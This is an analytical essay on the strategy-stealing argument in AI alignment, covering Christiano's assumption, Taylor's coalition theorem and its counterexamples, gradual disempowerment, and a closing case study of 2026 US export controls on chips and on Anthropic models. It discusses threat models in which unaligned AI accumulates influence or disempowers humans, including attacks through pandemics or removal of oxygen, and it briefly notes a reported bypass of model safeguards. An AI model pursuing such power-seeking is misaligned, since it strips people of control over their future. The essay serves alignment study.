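# Flexible Resources and Influence in Strategy-Stealing Arguments about AI

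## The strategy-stealing argument and what it means by flexible influence

The strategy-stealing argument concerns what happens to human influence over the future if some powerful AI systems pursue goals of their own. According to the argument, if people start with most of the world's resources and have AI that does what they want and is as capable as any rival's, they should keep roughly the share they started with, because they can do whatever a hostile or indifferent AI does to get ahead. Researchers call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its user or owner wants, and unaligned if it pursues something else.

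The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. For some two-player games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow that strategy. "Stealing" here means using a strategy that the second player could have used. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied the idea to competition between humans and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), and most later discussion starts from that post.

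### Ninety-nine groups

In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether humans can hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up going to things humans like. The obvious worry is that the AI will accumulate resources faster than people do, so its share will grow beyond 1%.

If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and its own aligned AI, every group can do the equivalent of whatever the unaligned AI does with its 1%. There are then a hundred players of the same size using equally good methods, and there is no reason to expect any of them to come out ahead. Each should finish with about 1% of the total, so the human groups together should finish with about 99%. Jessica Taylor had already reached this conclusion for a class of abstract games in *Strategies for Coalitions in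 Unit-Sum Games*. These are expected shares, and the actual ones may differ because a group goes bankrupt or the AI gets lucky.

An undated essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, applies the same reasoning to money. Two investors start with $50 each. One triples her money every year and the other doubles his. After five years the faster investor has 88% of their combined wealth, and after ten years she has 98%. A single loss would reduce the slower investor's share by a fixed amount, but a lasting gap in growth rates reduces it to almost nothing. The essay proposes closing the gap by copying the competitor's strategy. In its example, a hedge fund with $1 million mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor. It then splits the remaining $900,000 into nine equal funds, each of which trades the way the competitor does. Together the nine should keep about 90% of the total, though they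 never recover the lost tenth. The argument applies only to shares of the total, not to the size of anyone's fortune.

"Copying" is a loose word for what the groups do. The hedge-fund essay takes it fairly literally, so it treats secrecy as a main obstacle, because firms hide their methods and people may be unable to understand an AI's plans at all. In the comments under his post, however, Christiano explains that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, so it doesn't need to watch the rival and imitate it. Wei Dai, who questioned him about this at length, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name.

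On Christiano's reading, the human groups need AI that searches for plans as well as the rival does and that searches on their behalf. He therefore ranks failure to align AI as the most important way the argument could fail. For example, if every sufficiently smart AI filled the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

### Why the influence has to be flexible

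The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. By "flexible" he means that humans can decide later what to do with the influence. They need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips knows from the start what it will use its resources for.

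The strategy-stealing assumption holds that a good plan for reaching one distant goal can be translated into a good plan for gathering influence that would serve many goals. It therefore denies that an aligned AI has to be better than an unaligned one just to stay level. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised that possibility when he summarised the post, because an unaligned AI has one goal to serve while an aligned AI has to serve people who have not settled on theirs. Wei Dai objected that an unaligned AI is trying to bring about a particular end, not to "acquire influence", and that a human group cannot literally run the same plan. Christiano accepted this description but replied that the assumption asserts exactly this translation, and that he was interested in the ways it might fail.

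Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, restated the assumption in a form that depends entirely on this step. He imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, competing with a paperclip maximiser. The two gather resources, fight and bargain in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the maximiser turns its resources into paperclips and the utilitarian turns theirs into whatever they value.

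The argument relies on a distinction between labour and the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the parents supply the values and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do everything people do, but that does not mean human values will be. A person's AI could defend its owner's interests and earn resources for the owner to spend.

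Carlsmith concludes that the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is an agent with values he compares to those of locusts, which wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would refuse to copy that strategy. The assumption therefore holds only if the best way to gather resources doesn't depend on what they are ultimately for. In answer to a question, Carlsmith remarked that it was no surprise the idea came out of a broadly consequentialist tradition, one that judges actions by their results. People who refuse to lie or steal have given up some of the strategies available to their rivals.

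The strategy-stealing argument applies best to money, because a dollar is worth the same whoever earned it and its owner doesn't have to say what it is for. Christiano writes that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's money-making exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead", and he expects the same to be true of most kinds of resource gathering.

He is less sure that other strategies can be copied. An agent can get ahead by working mainly with people who share its values, and a group can copy that only if its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore steal this strategy from a minority, but not vice versa. He is even less sure that copying works for manoeuvres inside a parliament with obscure rules.

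### Resources or influence

Christiano alternates between "resources" and "influence". His example opens with shares of resources, and the outcome he hopes for is also a share of resources. In between, each human group "acquires influence" as effectively as the AI does, and the humans end up with 99% of the influence. He later writes that preferences carry weight because the agents who have them control "resources and other forms of influence", which makes resources one kind of influence among several.

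The slide from resources to influence would do no harm if 99% of the resources reliably brought 99% of the influence. But that is a substantial claim about politics and society, and the symmetry between a hundred equal groups doesn't establish it. People could own a great deal and have little say in the laws that govern their property, so someone who looked only at what they owned could miss their loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end state of this kind, in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous and may keep their formal authority, but have permanently lost any effective influence over where civilisation is going.

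Wei Dai came close to the same difficulty in the comments. He asked what would happen if a user failed to see that some kind of resource was valuable, and checked that "resources" included things other than physical goods, such as control of strategic locations, reputations, and technologies that take a long time to develop. Christiano answered that a user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to pursue those instead. Wei Dai replied that a chess player can see a superhuman opponent taking up better positions and still be unable to stop it, unless they let their own AI choose every move. His concern was how much control the user would have to give up. But the example also distinguishes knowing which resource matters from being able to get it, which Christiano's answer does not do. A user may know that a strategic location is valuable but be unable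 to take it because someone else already occupies it.

Other definitions in this literature tend to start from clear examples. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" to mean, roughly, the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. His examples are money and general-purpose technologies for computing and energy. A judge's office or a bishop's standing fits this definition less well, since each helps with some objectives but hardly at all with others.

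*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* begins by equating power with flexible influence and assigning humanity 100% of it. The essay later concedes that power differs from one set of values to another. For example, the death of every human might increase an AI's power but could not increase humanity's. This makes it hard to know what total a 90% share of power is measured against.

Wei Dai also objected to the word "assumption", which suggested to him a premise taken for granted, when Christiano seemed to be proposing a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he meant something to assume for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal of making it true. Wei Dai then asked which assumption he meant, because he thought that people, including the two of them, were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims. The narrow claim is that humans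 can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The broader one adds that the universe and human values are such that capturing it leads to a good outcome. The narrow claim could be true even if the broader one is false. For example, Wei Dai suggested that a good future may depend on making some momentous decisions early, before anyone has done much further thinking or computing. Humans who postponed those decisions while racing to gather resources might keep their full share of influence but lose most of its potential value.

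The distinction matters when testing the argument. Evidence that people can keep their wealth bears on part of the narrow claim, but it does not settle whether they can keep other forms of influence, and it bears only indirectly on whether things go well.

Christiano says there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption and that it "isn't really true". He nevertheless thinks it is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were true, and then study the risk from each way it could fail. A poll attached to the post asked readers for the probability that he was right about this. The median of the 23 answers was 28%, and only four were above 50%. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of opinion outside the forum, but it shows that readers there did not generally agree with him.

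He also remarks in passing that a large human coalition has another option, since a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad" without copying it. Elsewhere in the post he suggests that a majority could tax savers if an AI gained ground by saving while humans spent. These replies are sensible and may well be stronger than the argument they supplement. But passing a tax or enforcing a ban requires a legislature, courts, officials and a public that goes along with them. It requires influence over collective outcomes (results that bind everyone), and the argument about bank accounts gives no reason to think that a group with 99% of the money will have that influence.

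The gap is central to a dispute over gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as they come to rely on AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. In their example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. The strategy-stealing argument is a natural reply. Douglas lists it first among the most prominent counterarguments to the paper in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). He compares it to investing in index funds, where somebody who owns a slice of the whole market keeps pace with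 it whichever companies win. The reply works if a share of the economy also brings a share of influence over the state and the culture. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argues that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, though he says he is not certain. He thinks this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. CBS News covered gradual disempowerment in October 2026 under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

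### What makes a resource flexible

Christiano defines flexible influence by what its holder can do with it. He does not list the properties something must have to qualify, but the steps of the argument imply four.

Flexible influence must be divisible, or the humans could not split their 99% into 99 equal parts. It must be transferable, so that the same transaction can deliver it to one party as easily as another and a group can get what it lacks from whoever has it. Because people will decide only later what they want, it must also be storable without losing value and usable for any purpose they might choose.

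Money has all four properties to a high degree, while a seat on a city council has almost none. The councillor cannot divide her seat, sell it, or save this year's votes for later, and she can use it only on matters that come before the council. Many holdings fall in between. A reputation for honesty, for example, lasts for years and is useful in many kinds of dealings, but its owner cannot transfer it to someone else, and some uses would destroy it.

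Even money has the four properties only under certain conditions. In an interview with Duvenaud recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin (2025) made the optimistic case that if humans own all the AIs, the profits will go to humans, who will end up richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the owners would by then be a small group who neither produced the value nor decided what happened, and who did not understand the machine economy they owned. He was not sure that anyone would keep respecting their property rights. He granted that he had no decisive story, and that humans might plausibly go on collecting a small rent forever. But ownership is a legal relation, so a bank balance can be stored for a century only if somebody enforces the claim for that long, and enforcement is a collective outcome.

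### Buying influence and cashing it in

If some kinds of influence lack the four properties, the argument can still cover them through conversion, which means turning one kind of power into another. The argument needs conversion to work in two directions, for different reasons. A group can turn resources into influence, as when a company pays for lobbyists or a donor funds a campaign. It can also turn influence into resources, as when an official leaves government for a well-paid job that the office made possible.

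A group's share of influence can be stated as a single figure only if its different forms of influence can be converted into a common resource. Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1% of the world's wealth and has also become the one adviser whom a finance ministry always follows. The 1% figure leaves out its influence over the ministry. The natural way to include that influence is to value it at whatever the AI could get for it, such as the contracts it could steer to itself or the sum a rival would pay it to step aside. If the AI could get nothing for it, the AI would still influence the ministry, but there would be no figure to add to its 1%. The same applies to humans, whose votes, public offices and inherited deference count towards their 99% only if they can turn them into something that keeps its value as the AI grows.

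The 99 human groups have money, but their rival is getting its way through the ministry, so they can copy it only if they can buy a comparable position. While the post of adviser is vacant, the symmetry survives in a weak form, since a hundred equal candidates each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting it. Once one of them has it, the other 99 are no longer in the same situation as the winner, even though they know exactly how the winner got it. They would have to buy the adviser out, buy the minister, or pay for a second ministry that matters as much as the first.

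The two directions can also fail separately. A position may be open to any buyer with enough money but earn nothing, so a wealthy group can match its rival's influence only by spending down the share it was trying to protect. Another position may enrich its holder even though outsiders cannot buy it. A rival that already holds such a position draws an income from it that the other groups cannot copy, and the gap in growth rates opens again.

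## The coalition theorem behind the argument

The formal result behind Christiano's hundred equal groups is a theorem that Jessica Taylor posted in January 2017. She wanted to know how much of a contested total a group can guarantee itself when it doesn't know important facts about the world. She showed that a large enough coalition can secure roughly its proportional share by copying its opponents.

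### Players, shares and symmetry

Taylor's theorem concerns unit-sum games, in which each of n players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on a fact, x, that no player knows. In a contest over energy, for example, x might be whether a new kind of reactor will work.

A game of this sort is symmetric if each player's share depends only on what the players do, not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and nobody else's share changes.

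Taylor states the condition as a formula that covers every possible reordering of the players, which is too strong if read literally. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, traces the same error to a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. If three players each move round one place, the formula moves their actions in the wrong direction, so players are assigned somebody else's choice. Ham proves that with three or more players, a game can satisfy the formula only if everyone always gets the same payoff. In a unit-sum game, each player would then get 1/n whatever happened, so the players would have nothing to compete for. Limiting the condition to swaps of two players fixes the problem. Ham shows that these swaps are enough to define full symmetry, and Taylor's proof needs only swaps.

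A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over their joint actions, so members can act at random and still coordinate. For instance, two members might toss a coin to decide who plays red and who plays blue.

### The theorem and its proof

Let k be any whole number greater than 1. Taylor's Theorem 2 states that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, then, given the policies of the other coalitions, it has a policy that brings it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever x turns out to be.

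The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as a single rival group. The rivals make up at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition is at least k − 1 times their size. It can form k − 1 teams, each the same size as the rival group, perhaps with some members left over. Each team draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the rivals, independently of them and of the other teams. The leftover members can do anything.

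There are now k groups of equal size, each drawing its actions independently from the same distribution. Swapping the rivals one for one with the members of any team therefore leaves the probability of every combination of actions unchanged. By symmetry, the swap also exchanges the two groups' shares, so their expected shares must be equal.

The same reasoning applies to every team, so all k groups expect the same amount. Together they can't expect more than 1, because the total is 1 and the leftover members can't have a negative amount. The rivals therefore expect at most 1/k, and the coalition expects the rest.

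Christiano's example corresponds to k = 100. Suppose 990 of 1,000 players belong to the coalition and ten do not. The coalition forms 99 teams of ten, and each team plays as the outsiders play. Each of the hundred groups expects 1% of the total, so the coalition expects 99%. If the outsiders have found an unusually good policy, perhaps because they guessed correctly about x, each of the 99 teams benefits from it as much as the outsiders do, without needing to know why it works.

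The coalition must know the rivals' policy but does not need to see their moves. Taylor worried about spying, because a small group can probably watch a large one more easily than the reverse, and a large coalition might struggle to keep a shared plan secret. Her proof avoids this problem because only members of the same team need to coordinate, and each team is no bigger than the rival group. Knowing the rivals' policy is still a demanding requirement, which Christiano meets by supposing that the aligned AI searches for plans as its rival does.

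The guarantee applies to the coalition as a whole and only if it is a majority. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows how badly a minority can do, even under symmetric rules. Suppose 100 players each pick one of 1,000 possible actions, and those who picked the most popular action divide the total equally. A coalition of 51 can choose an action at random and have every member take it. Each of the other 49 players has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it, so their combined expected share is less than 0.1% of the total.

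None of the ninety-nine human groups is guaranteed its 1% on its own. If fifty-one groups combined against the others, they could take nearly everything, and some of the losing groups might be human.

### Three players who lose to two

The theorem's guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 51%, 60% or 66% of the players can be sure of only half the total, because k is 2 in each case. At two-thirds of the players, k becomes 3 and the guarantee rises to two-thirds. One might suspect that a better proof would raise the guarantee between steps, so that 60% of the players could always get 60%.

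Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, showed a few days later that this is impossible. His original example was complicated, and he later adopted a simpler one from a commenter called cousin_it. Five players each choose red or blue. Each player who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and the others split the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.

Two of the players form a pair and always choose different colours. The other three form a rival coalition and may see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The four blues pay 1 each, and the lone red, a member of the pair, collects 4. The pair gains 3 overall and the trio loses 3. If two of the trio choose blue and one chooses red, the three blues pay 1 each and the two reds collect 1.5 each. The trio pays 2 and collects 1.5, so it loses 0.5.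 Swapping the colours gives the same results, so the trio always loses at least 0.5.

Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game. Players with the less popular colour then split the whole total, and the rest get nothing. The trio's best outcome is to have one of the two winners, which gives 60% of the players 50% of the total, exactly what the theorem guarantees.

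The trio did follow Taylor's recipe. Two of its members copied the pair by choosing different colours, and they did as well as the pair did. The pair's strategy takes two people, so the third member was left over, and whichever colour that player chose became the more popular one. Armstrong pointed out that the two copiers could abandon the third player and keep their gains. Each pair would then have half the total, and the third player would have nothing. The theorem adds up what a coalition's members receive, so it does not capture that player's loss.

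A majority can get more than its proportional share in this game, as a reader noticed after objecting that the game simply punishes majorities. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four can form two complete pairs and get two-thirds of the total against three opponents, though it has only 57% of the players. The trio loses because it has an odd number of players.

Armstrong's general version has as many colours as the minority has members, and each member chooses a different one. If there are 34 of them and 66 opponents, some colour must have at most one opponent on it, because putting two on each colour would take 68. The minority therefore gets at least half the total with about a third of the players. The effect shrinks as the minority does. When seven players face 993, their opponents can form 141 teams of seven with six people left over, and the seven can hold them to 141/142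 of the total, or 99.296%, instead of the 99.3% that would match their share of the players. Leftover players hardly matter at the proportions Christiano had in mind.

### What the theorem assumes about the total

The proof applies to money, energy, political influence or anything else to the extent that it has the properties of the shares in the game.

The theorem assumes that the resource can be divided into shares. It can also be applied to something indivisible, such as a single decision that binds everyone, if we treat a share as a chance of getting one's way. Ninety-nine human groups competing with one AI to write a constitution then have a 99% chance that one of them will write it. But each group has only a 1% chance, and if one of them wins, the other 98 may dislike its constitution nearly as much as they would the AI's. When the groups divide a stock of energy, each gets some to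 use as it likes. A coalition whose members want different things can therefore be content with 99% of the energy and still have good reason to worry about a 99% chance of writing the constitution.

The theorem also assumes that the total is fixed. Symmetry alone ensures that every team expects as much as the rivals do, so the copying step doesn't need this assumption. The assumption is needed to turn that comparison into a definite fraction of a fixed amount. If players can destroy part of the total, a coalition may keep ninety-nine times as much as its rivals and still be left with very little.

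An undated post, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, makes this objection with a two-player game. At most one of A and B can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and an outcome with no winner at 0, but A values a victory for B at 2, while B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that nobody wins. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

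If A passes, B will press the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A, because B would win 60% of the time. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once and B wins without pressing the button. The two had identical moves, but B was more willing to risk ruining everything, and A could not copy that willingness without giving up the values it was trying to serve. The game is also asymmetric, since the players' payoffs differ, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a variable total. Still, B's advantage depends on an outcome in which both lose, and a game with a fixed total has no such outcome.

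Ryan Greenblatt, whose use of the idea the post criticises, replied that if people had essentially solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the very long run. He doubted that racing to settle space would waste much, because he thought a small fraction of available resources could send out probes at close to the maximum speed, though he was not confident of this. The post's author answered with a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and spend half of their holdings competing for a second, which they end up splitting equally. This uses up a quarter of the combined total, but each player still has 50% of what remains. In another example from the same exchange, the weaker side loses everything. Waste therefore weakens the strategy-stealing argument less than threats do, provided that both sides waste equally.

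### When it matters who you are

Symmetry is the assumption that separates money most sharply from other kinds of power. Neither Taylor nor Armstrong gives an example of what happens without it, but a simple one is possible. Suppose five players divide a total, and whoever sits in seat one gets half of it regardless of how anyone plays. The other four are 80% of the players, and in a symmetric game Taylor's theorem would guarantee them 80% of the total. Here they can get at most 50%, even if they know the first player's strategy and copy it perfectly, because the first player's half comes with the seat.

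The proof fails at the step where players one and two exchange actions, because this no longer exchanges their shares. The half stays with the seat. Letting the holder sell the seat would not help the other four players either. No holder would accept less than the half that the seat brings in, so the buyers would pay as much as they gained. A sole right to put proposals to a vote or unequal voting weights can create a seat of this kind.

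This difficulty arises even in the original setting of strategy-stealing. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) gives an example from the board game Go. Black moves first, and White usually receives extra points in compensation. Black can effectively become the second player by passing on the first turn, but doesn't receive White's extra points. The same moves that win narrowly for White can therefore lose for Black.

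Taylor's symmetry condition also excludes games in which it matters who is allied with whom. Before suggesting the colours, cousin_it had proposed a game in which five people each name a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Two players who name each other will beat the other three. Armstrong replied that this game is not symmetric in Taylor's sense. Suppose players two and three both name player one, who names player two. Players two and three have taken the same action, so symmetry requires that they get the same payoff, but only player two has a partner. An outsider can copy everything an ally does without becoming an ally. Much political influence consists of being chosen by someone else, and Taylor's games leave it out by definition.

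Taylor herself raised a related problem. In the real world, the best way to gather resources depends on the gatherer's circumstances, such as their location. A player in the middle of a desert who copies a successful fisherman's movements will not catch any fish. She suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources, so that the player in the desert copies the fisherman's skill at exploiting what is nearby. She added that it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy this way, and left the question for further work. Her reinterpretation makes it possible to state what copying would mean for players in different places. The proof also needs those places to be equally good, which the reinterpretation doesn't ensure, because two players who apply the same skill to a harbour and a desert won't get the same share.

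Differences of this kind also separate humans from AI systems. One reader of the 2021 essay observed that an unaligned AI could use pandemics, food shortages or even the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere against people, while people could do little of the same sort in return. Even if both sides had the technology for such attacks, people would be more vulnerable because they have biological needs, such as breathing, that an AI does not.

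### How much the theorem supports

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* is sceptical that Taylor's results can support Christiano's model. It argues that the game-theoretic notion almost never applies directly to the AI scenarios in which people invoke it. Christiano's setting has many players acting at once, and Taylor's theorems cover such games but are too weak for the use Christiano makes of them. The essay also notes that Theorem 1 concerns a very specific type of game, and that Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size with prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. These criticisms are fair, but humans who start with 99% easily meet the size requirement, and a comparable search procedure may provide the knowledge, although symmetry is much harder to supply.

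The essay also identifies an assumption that is not part of the theorem. In Christiano's model, a group's share of influence is roughly proportional to the share of achievable value it can obtain, measured against what it could obtain if everyone were aligned, so 99% of the influence secures 99% of the value of the best possible future. This may be reasonable for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, if each additional galaxy supports as many as the last, but it is much less reasonable for someone who wants a worldwide ban on a dangerous weapon. If the owners of 99% of the world's resources observe the ban and the owners of the other 1% build the weapon, the ban may achieve almost nothing.

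The essay raises doubts about the idea but still presents it as useful for thinking about competition. In some contests, success depends mainly on controlling a single resource, and everyone can see how to get more of it. Nobody then needs to steal a strategy, and competitors' starting shares roughly predict their final ones.

Hubinger uses "strategy-stealing" differently, for a property of a single AI system or of the method that trains it. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces are about equally good at pursuing any goal people might want to give them. To measure this, he ranks all possible actions from best to worst for a given goal. He then finds the smallest top fraction, q, such that picking an action at random from that fraction would serve the goal at least as well as the AI does. The AI's optimisation power for the goal is −log₂ q. An AI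 that does as well as a random pick from the best eighth of actions has a power of 3, and one that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 has a power of 10. The training method is compatible if the standard deviation of this power across the relevant goals is small.

This comes close to a formal version of Christiano's claim that a good plan for one distant goal translates into a good plan for others, but it doesn't depend on how many players are on each side. Hubinger's example is an AI aligned with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai wants the company to make money, and presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose the AI tries to do whatever he asks but is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, because profit is easier to measure. He might give it more and more power for the profits, or because competition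 forces him to, and his other values would lose ground to his interest in revenue.

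## Compute and energy under United States export controls

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, suits the strategy-stealing argument almost as well as money does. An owner can split it among many users, rent it out by the hour and move it between tasks in minutes. Unused compute can't be saved for later, but the chips last for years. Owners can also convert money into compute and back. Money buys land and electricity, chips turn the electricity into compute, and customers pay for what the compute produces. If every buyer faced the same terms at each step, a hundred equal groups could all make these conversions at the same speed, and a group's share of one resource would be a fair guide to its share of the others.

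US export controls interrupted this chain in two places in 2026. The controls require companies to get a licence before they supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. They kept Chinese companies that had plenty of electricity from buying the best chips, and for nineteen days they kept Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from selling access to its two most advanced systems.

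### Electricity without chips

Money alone does not secure a powered data centre, because a landowner may refuse to sell, a planning authority may withhold permission, and a utility may have no spare capacity. None of these obstacles stopped Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, from building a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 three buildings were in operation, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Satellite images show that villages were demolished to make room. A company without official support might have waited much longer for the land.

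Electricity was not the obstacle either, since China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) suggest that China's power build-out could help it narrow the gap in AI.

Yet Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This estimate comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling units, which show how much heat the buildings can shed and so how much power the equipment can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site probably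 holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs.

A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, but even at the upper end, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much computing power as the site.

Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each provide about as much compute as 2.5 H100s. If Huawei could have installed one of these in place of each chip at Horinger, the site would have about three and a half times its present compute, and Colossus 2 would have four times as much compute as Horinger instead of fourteen times. Weaker chips therefore explain much of the gap, and the greater size of Colossus 2 explains the rest. Extra power does not close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Horinger's power use to double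 to 351 megawatts by early 2028 while its compute rises by only about three-quarters.

Huawei cannot easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect its products to improve substantially by 2030 but conclude that export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. More electricity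 would not relieve either shortage, and more money would help only slowly, because improving factories and chip designs takes years.

The United States could change China's position much faster by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. How much compute a megawatt of power in China can support therefore depends heavily on US export policy, which the owner of that power does not control.

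AI developers can get around the shortage by renting data centres they do not own. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site, and Anthropic as its user, so even competitors trade compute with each other. But the law could restrict renting too. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software over the cloud does not count as an export, but a bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

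### From compute back to money

The controls have slowed the conversion of Chinese electricity into compute without stopping it. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The system reused earlier work for most of the input, a technique called caching, so the chips would perform worse on entirely new text.

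DeepSeek puts its revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper (叶, 2026). A chip that earned this around the clock would bring in about a million yuan a year. The figure leaves out the cost of the chip, the building and the electricity, so it doesn't show how profitable the business is. But it does mean a Chinese company can turn chips into revenue, and revenue into more chips, without using American ones.

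The supply of chips still limits how fast it can do so. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could make. A competitor that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can copy the plan of building data centres and selling what they produce, but it gets less compute for its effort in each round, so the gap compounds.

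### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

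Officials call this an "is-informed" letter because they use it to inform a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nobody had used one so broadly before.

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power fits the order well. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology,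 the order went against its published advice on remote access, and a rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority, but the order took effect at once, before a court could rule.

Anthropic still owned the new models' weights, the numbers produced by training, and it kept its money, staff and older models. The letter did not forbid American customers to use the new models, but Anthropic had no permission to serve anyone else and no practical way to serve only Americans. More chips would not have helped. Anthropic needed a licence, which it could not buy on the market and could get only by satisfying the officials with the power to grant one.

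The government cited security concerns. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' full hacking abilities, and another US company had taken the matter to senior officials. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the company was a deliberate target, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

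Whatever the reason, the order broke the symmetry that Taylor's coalition theorem depends on. Two companies with equally capable models and the same commercial plan could have had different results that month because only one had received a letter.

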